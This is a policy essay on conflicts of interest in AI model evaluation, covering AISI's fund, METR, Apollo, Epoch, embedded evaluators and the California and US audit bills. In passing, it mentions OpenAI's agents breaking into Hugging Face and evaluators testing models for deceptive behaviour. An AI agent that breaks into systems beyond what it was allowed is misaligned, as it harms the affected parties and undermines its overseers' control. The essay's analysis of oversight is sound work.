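The UK's AI Security Institute leads a research fund that accepts money from companies whose models it tests. The fund, called the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and pays outside researchers to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services and named Anthropic as a backer without giving an amount. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic contributed computing resources.

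OpenAI and Microsoft became backers of the fund in February 2026, when it grew to more than £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The other backers include charities, private investors, and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

| Company | Contribution | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m grant | 21% |
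| AWS | Up to £5m in computing credits | Up to 19%, if the total includes the credits |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, no public amount | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No public amount | Unknown |

OpenAI's share exceeds both the 10% limit for American rating agencies and the 15% threshold for auditors. Under a 15% cap, OpenAI could have contributed about £3.8 million if the other backers had still given £21.4 million. Outsiders could not check a cap on industry's combined share. Assuming the total includes all the AWS credits, industry's share would exceed half if Anthropic and Microsoft together gave more than £2.9 million.

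These shares are less worrying than they would be for a testing budget, because the money goes to outside researchers. If OpenAI stopped giving, the loss would fall on academics rather than AISI's testers. OpenAI's grant also equals only about 9% of one year's spending at AISI.

The companies also have limited influence over who gets the grants. AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describe this process:

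1. Applicants submit a short proposal, and AISI's research sponsors review its quality. From this stage on, the fund considers reviewers' conflicts of interest.
2. The sponsors help shortlisted applicants write a full application.
3. A panel that excludes the sponsors assesses it.
4. Each funder may also review and score applications by its own criteria.
5. A selection board makes the final decision.

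The first round attracted more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. This is plausible because OpenAI announced its grant after the reviews were complete. In another round, though, the fourth step would let a company favour research it liked, as the tobacco companies did.

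Publication rules also depend on who provides the money. The fund decides on restrictions case by case and advises researchers to check with their funder for any requirements before releasing results. A standard right to publish, regardless of who paid, would be safer.

Developers have personal links to the fund as well. According to the AI Security Institute, expert advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. ARIA, a British public research agency, also backs the fund. Onwurah objected in her letter that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to keep that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, which she called a clear conflict of interest.

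The fund's published rules don't separate grant-making from model testing. They keep sponsors off the final panel, but that protects applicants from favouritism and doesn't address developers' involvement. AISI could separate the two fairly simply by barring anyone who raises money from developers from testing their models or editing the reports, and by handing the fund's dealings with companies to an outside administrator. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, already helps administer OpenAI's grant.

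The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the fund's website later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI expects to run other academic grants, so the question of how to handle developers' gifts will probably come up again.

A separate body, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, is due to receive a much larger gift of up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, alongside £100 million of public money. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats. A one-for-one co-funding rule that counted in-kind support would limit the credits to £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the lab's job is not to judge their models. Still, the government that oversees these developers will depend on their products for part of its biological defences, and HM Treasury presented their support as a vote of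 confidence in Britain.

### Hiring from the companies under test

An institute cannot test frontier models well without people who know how developers build them. AISI's technical staff include senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know which questions to ask, but some may hope to return to those companies.

Staff also move from the institutes to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves can affect an institute's work even if nobody promises favours, because a tester who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year may avoid antagonising it now.

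Government pay makes it harder to prevent conflicts of interest among institute staff. Ordinary US federal salaries stop at just under $200,000 a year, while senior researchers at developers can earn several times that. A long ban on joining a developer after leaving an institute would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, but it would also put off many of the people an institute most needs. Barring staff from testing a former employer's models for a year or two would deter fewer of them. Even that could be difficult at a centre with money for about 40 people, because its only expert on a subject may have come from the company being tested.

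### Answering to ministers

When a government funds an institute, politicians rather than developers hold most of the powers that come with paying for it. Ministers or legislators set its budget and appoint its leaders, and they can close it or decide what it publishes. An institute can therefore be independent of industry but not of the government, as the American centre's recent history shows.

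In April 2026 the government fired the centre's director within days of hiring him, the Associated Press reported. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official told The Information that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

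In November the Associated Press gave a somewhat different account. Two former government officials told it that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and a forthcoming report on risks, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". "SI", or super intelligence, is the president's preferred term for AI.

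Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and neither describes the White House changing or blocking a finding. Some people think a closer link could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions or soften findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement is harder to defend than an open transfer, because it leaves no public record of who can approve or delay a report.

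The critics' second worry also shows how political control can bring back industry influence. A government that wants developers to build quickly may protect them from bad news without being asked. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor them. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, a kind of lobbying that no funding cap would count as a contribution. OpenAI may be sincere, and a stronger centre would be useful, but a centre with few allies in Washington might hesitate to offend a company that lobbies for it.

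Britain's arrangements are calmer, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is also close to the government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up both posts for personal reasons and become AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. Her two roles gave AISI a direct way to get its findings to the prime minister. They also meant that one of AISI's leaders was helping to shape policy that an alarming AISI report might make look bad.

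The AI Office has a similar weakness despite its legal powers. Its officials can investigate a developer, but the Commission imposes the fines, and it also has to consider European competitiveness and trade with the United States. Developers do not fund the office, but they can lobby the people who make the final decision.

A legislature could make such institutes more independent of ministers by fixing directors' terms, setting multi-year budgets and requiring publication by a deadline. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep some control, since these institutes handle secrets about weapons and spend public money, but they could still let other countries check the work. AISI began joint testing with its American counterpart in the centre's early days. Because the two institutes answer to different governments, if one government suppressed a finding, the other institute might still report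 it, provided it also had access to the model and was free to publish.

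## Private evaluators of frontier models

Private evaluators do not answer to ministers, but they have to raise their own money. Some charge the developers whose models they test, some rely on donations, and some do both. Donors can also have ties to developers, so an evaluator that refuses corporate money is not automatically independent.

### What a map of funders can show

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which appears on the website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, identified who ran each evaluation named in 75 public system cards and looked for that evaluator's funders. Outsiders ran about 166 of the 519 evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some take money from the developers they help to evaluate.

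Most of the visible money comes from a small group of charities, companies and governments. Even if all funders picked evaluators at random, a few would end up with more than their share by luck. The study found significantly more concentration than this. That is not evidence of favouritism, because few organisations can do this work and funders who choose carefully will often choose the same ones.

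The map can include only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. If a developer leaves an unwelcome evaluation out of its system card, the map does not count it. An evaluator that names all its funders can also look more compromised than one that names none. Counting evaluations also gives an automated overnight test the same weight as a month of work by a team of specialists. The study therefore supports its call for more transparency better than it supports any judgement about which evaluators to trust.

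### Refusing fees and charging them

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. An evaluator can evidently operate without developers' money, though lesser-known ones may find it harder to attract such donors.

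METR has also tightened its rules on gifts from individuals. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to donations from developers' employees if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. Under that rule, an evaluator with a $20 million budget could have taken almost $10 million from people whose wealth might depend on the companies it was evaluating. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by a frontier company's employee or at an employee's direction. Without the second restriction, a wealthy employee could give through a charitable fund in someone else's name.

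METR still gets free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would raise METR's everyday costs. The earlier appeal listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. Suppose an evaluator spends $20 million a year in cash and uses free tokens that would cost another $5 million at list prices. Developers then supply a fifth of its resources, although its accounts may show no income from them.

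Apollo Research takes the opposite approach. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until better funding mechanisms exist. It sets these limits:

- Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Outside its evaluation contracts, it does not take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
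- It removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The rule on side grants addresses a problem familiar to company auditors. Without it, a developer could pay a modest fee for an evaluation, then reward a friendly evaluator with a generous research grant a few months later. But Apollo's published norms do not limit the share of its income that can come from one developer, so Apollo could follow all four rules and still depend heavily on a single client.

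There is a decent argument for charging developers for evaluations. They can afford the work, and a donor who pays for it subsidises them with money that could have funded research they would never buy. An evaluator that charges a proper price can also hire people who would otherwise join a developer, whereas METR told potential donors that fundraising limited its ability to recruit. In the earlier inequality, however, V (what an evaluator has to lose) includes fees and access for Apollo, and access and tokens for METR. METR's position is safer as long as its donors do not care what the results are.

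Developers can also fund evaluation research collectively. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It makes grants to outside researchers and was originally administered by a nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, so no developer directly funded a particular researcher. But the developers' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund, and it describes outside assessments largely as a way to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them, although a good assessment must also be able to refute them.

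### FrontierMath

A developer's control over information can do more damage than its money. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by specialists. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about its role.

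Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check results itself. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check a verbal promise, and the people best placed to object did not know they had a reason to ask.

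In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems to get its earlier, higher score, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated. But it does show why evaluators need to run tests themselves, since a reader who knew only OpenAI's score would have had a very different idea of what the product could do.

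The main problems were late disclosure and access to the answers, and a cap on OpenAI's share of Epoch's income would not have dealt with either. Epoch's later commitments address both more directly. In *Funders*, Epoch AI promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. It also considers, when choosing partners, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not accidentally subsidise its partners.

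Epoch still works for OpenAI. Its list of contracts for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data and a tool for checking answers to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. Epoch has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. The list includes clients and projects but not fees, so readers can see which reports to examine closely but can't work out how much Epoch depends on any one developer.

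Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, explaining that gains would give it more money in a future where AI matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a group that studies AI, but it gives Epoch a financial interest in the success of companies it writes about. Anthropic's conditions for independence would rule out an evaluator that owned shares in the company it was evaluating. An index fund containing hundreds of companies would be less worrying than a large holding in one developer. If Epoch published its holdings, readers could see which of these its portfolio resembles.

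| Evaluator | Money from developers | Main protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | No gifts made or directed by frontier companies' employees | Free tokens and voluntary access |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No contingent pay, side grants or investments | Possible dependence on a large client |
| Epoch AI | Fees for some projects | Editorial independence, and disclosure of sponsorship and data access | Unpublished fees and AI stocks |

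METR's abandoned 50% rule is the only limit in these policies expressed as a share of funding. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has issued a shared standard, AEF-1, on independence, access and transparency. Shared terms especially help small evaluators, because without them an evaluator that insists on its right to publish may lose work to a rival that does not.

### Donors with ties to Anthropic

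Epoch depends far more on one charity than most overseers in this history have depended on any company. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has given Epoch about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That is 96% of the total on Epoch's list of donations of $70,000 or more, counting only those with published amounts. If a 15% per-payer cap had applied to donors and everyone else had given the same sums, Coefficient could have given about $390,000. Including Epoch's contract income in the total would raise that limit somewhat.

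Losing such a donor can be as serious as losing a large client. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings, reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests AI safety methods, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. Its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, leaving enough for a little over two more years at that rate of spending. Open Philanthropy had been a major donor, but the filing does not identify whose donations stopped or why. A large grant can cover several years, so one year of low revenue may mean little.

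Coefficient's money makes up 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety, according to the newsletter's estimate, which is based on grants of about $336 million since 2017. The estimate should be treated with caution because the article later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total giving to all causes since 2011. But Coefficient is almost certainly the dominant funder in the field, and it has argued that AI safety needs more funders.

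Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. He had earlier written that Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage. The newsletter found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient's grants.

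Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. Staff may sit on outside boards under certain conditions, but it encourages them to consider being observers instead. These rules are sensible for employees, but a trading ban does not by itself make anyone sell shares they already own, and rules for staff cannot remove a conflict that comes from the person who supplies the money.

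Jaan Tallinn has a more direct financial tie. He led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he is an observer on Anthropic's board and the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on risk management. According to the newsletter, an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on the rating method, and SaferAI does not publish a policy on disclosing conflicts of interest.

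SaferAI has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and later to the equivalent of 1.7. These cuts suggest that SaferAI isn't trying to flatter its funder's investment, but they don't rule out bias, because Anthropic has consistently ranked first among the companies it rates. A rater could lower every company's score and still favour one over its rivals. Equally, Anthropic may rank first because its practices are better. SaferAI publishes its method, which covers 65 criteria, so an outsider with no ties to Anthropic can score the same companies and compare the results. Outsiders can rarely do this for private tests of unreleased models.

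METR is somewhat independent of Coefficient, although its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Its current supporters include people who gave on the advice of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn also backs. As worded, METR's ban on gifts from frontier companies' employees does not cover those companies' investors, so it bars a junior engineer at Anthropic from giving $100 but not an early shareholder with far more at stake.

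The problem may soon grow. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* values at up to $37.8 billion, but did not name recipients. METR could not take the money while the founders directed it, but a foundation they had endowed and no longer controlled would be a harder case. If it still held Anthropic shares, a damaging report on the company could reduce the foundation's endowment.

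### The opposite bias

Evaluators with safety-minded donors may also have reasons to overstate risks. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that the same donors fund evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations, so these groups are in effect lobbying to create work for organisations with the same backers. Leicht recalls that Dan Hendrycks helped draft a California AI safety bill while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced political support.

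Press attention adds to the temptation to exaggerate. Leicht argues that a model that behaves deceptively in 1% of tests makes nearly as good a headline as one that does so in half of them. Developers may not mind, because frightening evidence of what a model can do is also evidence that the product is powerful. An evaluator could therefore please its donors, the press and its client with the same exaggerated result. The earlier inequality does not capture this problem because it deals only with leniency.

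Leicht would separate the people who perform evaluations from those who campaign for them. Evaluators would become ordinary companies with no political mission, and government institutes or civil society groups would hire them. That would weaken their link to safety donors. It would also give them a strong commercial interest in compulsory testing, as the audit firms' defence of the post-Enron rules shows. The proposal works best if developers are not the customers, since evaluators would otherwise replace a bias towards donors with a bias towards developers.

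In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. Neither the AI industry nor its most worried critics would have chosen this result. It doesn't prove that METR is unbiased, but an evaluator that wanted every result to make AI look powerful could easily have studied something else.

Some officials distrust these organisations more for their connections than for their findings. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics also objected to evaluators' ties, including those of people at METR, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety work.

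One case concerned METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from frontier developers. On that timeline, the marriage did not tie the investigator to a sitting OpenAI board member during the investigation, but there could still have been a conflict of interest if the appointment was already under discussion. A disclosure rule could cover positions that evaluators or their partners are negotiating, as well as those they hold.

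### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic said the evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk directly to staff. An evaluator who sees only a finished model cannot easily tell whether the company kept its promises while developing it.

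Accenture was the first partner. Its work includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies expect to invest a combined $2 billion. *Expecting to invest* is a loose term, and the total is not a fee. Some of it will presumably pay for staff and tools that Accenture can use for other clients.

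The two companies already had a large commercial relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December that they were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Accenture therefore earns money when its customers adopt Claude, in addition to anything Anthropic pays for evaluation. If the training let each of those staff bill an extra $10,000 a year (an invented figure), Accenture would gain $300 million a year, more than the $200 million in annual evaluation fees in the earlier example.

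This resembles the consulting work that Enron bought from Andersen, except that the money comes from other customers, so a cap on fees from Anthropic would not cover it. Accenture has a reason to find faults, because its customers would blame it if a model it had recommended caused serious damage. But it could avoid that blame by quietly asking Anthropic to fix a problem, while the public needs Accenture to report it. Stanciuc notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators must report.

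METR's team arrived in October. Anthropic gave its six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and other organisations. Having several evaluators is useful if they examine some of the same evidence, because each risks embarrassment if it misses what another finds. If Anthropic gives each a separate subject, it will get more reports, but no second evaluator will check them.

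SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to withdraw.

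The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic chose METR and can end its access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR's refusal of fees changes neither of Anthropic's powers. The point about friendships is also fair, but it is harder to act on, because a rule excluding everyone with friends at a leading developer would exclude many qualified people. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Working inside the company will probably create more conflicts. Factory auditors recorded fewer violations on repeat visits, and evaluators who spend months beside Anthropic's engineers will get to know them much better than those auditors knew the factory staff.

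Even so, Gyges may be asking too much of the arrangement. METR can be useful without the power to stop a release, as long as it can learn things that outsiders would not otherwise know and make them public. Whether it can make them public depends on the terms of publication.

### Who controls the evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR stated that, apart from what the report noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

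In a separate review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research, METR could compare the public version with a fuller one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists five passages that METR had read but the public had not, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could at least tell which parts they had to take on trust.

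The first large test of the embedded arrangement went less well for outside readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

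In October, Boero emphasized that METR was not subject to a veto, while EconoTimes emphasized that Anthropic could make redactions. Both proved right, but being free to publish a conclusion is much less valuable if readers cannot see the evidence for it.

According to METR, Anthropic wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. That is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could show competitors how to do the same, and many people who worry about AI would not want that. But the same reason could be given for withholding almost any evidence on this subject, including evidence that would embarrass Anthropic.

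METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. It also explained that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Missing evidence matters most when it is ambiguous. A reader might reasonably accept METR's word that a model had plainly passed or failed a test, but another competent team might interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and no outside team can now examine it.

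Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In October, METR probably had better access than almost any outside evaluator before it, but its report was harder to check than an ordinary benchmark score, which anyone with a computing budget can reproduce.

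A second evaluator could review the unredacted report under the same duty of confidentiality and publish whether it agreed. Anthropic already has contracts with two other evaluators, although Accenture would be a poor choice because it sells Claude. An outside referee could also decide disputed redactions, with instructions to protect trade secrets but not the company's reputation. Both changes would cost little compared with a $1 billion investment, but they would require Anthropic to give up a power it has so far kept, and no law yet obliges it to do so.

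## Payment rules in AI audit laws and bills

Until recently, private contracts determined what an AI evaluator could accept from the company it judged, just as METR's contract with Anthropic determined what METR could publish. In 2026 California enacted a payment rule for evaluators, and members of Congress introduced a bill with several more. Both the law and the bill let developers choose their evaluators, and neither limits the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one developer.

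### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The state Senate had approved the final version 37 to 0, though some commentary wrongly says the bill failed. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. Apollo Research already follows both rules voluntarily. It also refuses side grants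 from companies it evaluates, but SB 813 does not mention such grants.

SB 813's reference to market rates should stop a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with an inflated fee, but only if the agency knows the market rate. Few evaluators publish their fees, so the agency may have little to compare a given fee with. The market rate can also be too low to pay for proper work, as it was in Gujarat, and a fee at that rate would still satisfy the bill.

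An evaluator that earns $9 million of its $10 million a year from one developer, in flat fees at the going rate, would also satisfy the payment rule. The SEC's rule for rating agencies would bar it from rating that client. Under SB 813, the best-supported objection would rest on a vaguer clause about whether an IVO ensures that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgement. A separate independence clause prohibits operational or management dependence on the assessed company, but not financial dependence. Anthropic's conditions for its evaluators are stricter than the bill's on this point because they cover financial dependence.

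The agency could still tighten the rules. It has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation, and the law lists what it must consider "at a minimum", which seems to leave room for a per-payer cap. A company could object that the legislature expressly allowed payment at market rates and that the agency cannot take that permission away. A cap on total payments from one client would probably be easier to defend than a ban on payment.

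Developers will have a say in those criteria, and so in who is qualified to judge them, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Requiring the companies to be competitors may help a little, since if a criterion suits one developer's favourite evaluator, the others may object, but it does nothing about criteria that suit them all.

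Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on any changes in its funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to state how much each client pays. The evaluator with the $9 million client would have nothing new to report in a year when its funding stayed the same. An IVO can redact its reports to protect trade secrets if it explains the redaction and keeps the full version for five years. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, these reports will not start before 2029.

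SB 813 states that developers need not undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California, so none has to hire an IVO. This limits what the bill's payment rule can achieve. A developer that dislikes one evaluator's terms can hire another, use an evaluator without a designation, or forgo an audit. The agency can suspend or end a designation over a conflict of interest, but that penalty affects only evaluators that sought designation.

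### What the California legislature took out

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the bill through its drafts, and two of the deleted provisions would have made money matter more. Under one, from an early version, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This would have made a certificate valuable in much the same way that financial regulation made an AAA rating valuable. Developers would have been paying partly for legal protection, and would have wanted it from whichever certifier gave it most readily.

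The final law makes an audit relevant in such a lawsuit but not conclusive. This weakens the incentive to shop for a lenient evaluator, but also the incentive to hire any evaluator at all. A voluntary scheme may not achieve much without some reward for joining.

Early drafts would also have let the state cover its costs by charging fees to evaluators that applied for or held a designation. The final law contains no such fee and appropriates no money, so the agency must review applications, run working groups and investigate conflicts of interest with whatever budget it has. If it cannot afford to check an evaluator's claim of independence, it will have to accept the claim, as the SEC at first accepted LACE's figures.

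An earlier version of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, also became law. The legislature later dropped that condition.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of check

The main federal proposal began as part of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared with state laws. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), went to House committees on 23 July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

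The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two checks with different rules on money. The first is a yearly compliance audit of whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework. It applies to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The second is an ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO of whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough. It applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

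The rules for the compliance audit are fairly clear:

- The developer hires the auditor and may pay it.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- No payment, and no part of a payment, may depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor's report must list any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work.

The bill does not define "financial interest", but the term must exclude fees, since the next sentence allows them. It would clearly cover shares, so Epoch AI could not audit a developer whose stock it held directly. Stock held through an index fund is a less clear case. Accenture's case is even less clear, because it gains when Anthropic's models sell, but that gain is not necessarily an interest *in* Anthropic. A court or regulator could decide either way. The restriction covers only the developer and the auditor, so an auditor could rely on donations from one of the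 developer's early investors.

The bill leaves nearly everything about IVOs to regulations, which a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write. The regulations must require IVOs to report where their funding and revenue come from and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it has demonstrated its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and would have to revoke the licence if a later change compromised that independence.

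This seems much stricter than the rule for compliance auditors, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scheme. Each of the largest developers must retain an IVO. If the developers also pay, which the section on IVOs neither requires nor forbids, an IVO will depend financially on the industry it must be independent of. The Under Secretary could interpret independence as a matter of ownership and control, in which case the evaluator with the $9 million client might get a licence. Alternatively, the Under Secretary could disqualify evaluators that rely heavily on developers' fees, but would then need to set a threshold. With so few developers to pay, a 10% cap would force every IVO to find much of its budget elsewhere, and the bill provides no money for that.

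A strict reading could also prevent the duty to retain an IVO from ever taking effect. The duty begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with the capacity to take on work, and nobody can be licensed if no evaluator meets the test of independence. An Under Secretary who wanted the system to start would be under pressure to accept evaluators with closer ties to the industry.

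The section on IVOs does not repeat the ban on contingent payment, so as drafted the bill protects the narrower check better than the more important one. The regulations could add a ban, and it would be strange if they did not.

### Choice without control over the report

A developer would choose its IVO from the licensed ones, and the July bill doesn't stop it from replacing that IVO after a harsh report. In other respects, the developer would have less power over its IVO than Anthropic has over its embedded evaluators.

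The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. The developer therefore could not suppress a bad report by ending the contract, although doing so would still warn the next IVO. The developer would also be legally required to give the IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. An IVO under contract would then have little reason to fear losing access, but it would have no such right until a developer hired it.

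The developer would publish the report with certain material redacted, such as trade secrets or details that could endanger the public. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would review it within 30 days and could read the full text. Such a procedure could have helped METR in October. But the IVO could not request a review, even though it is best placed to know what was redacted.

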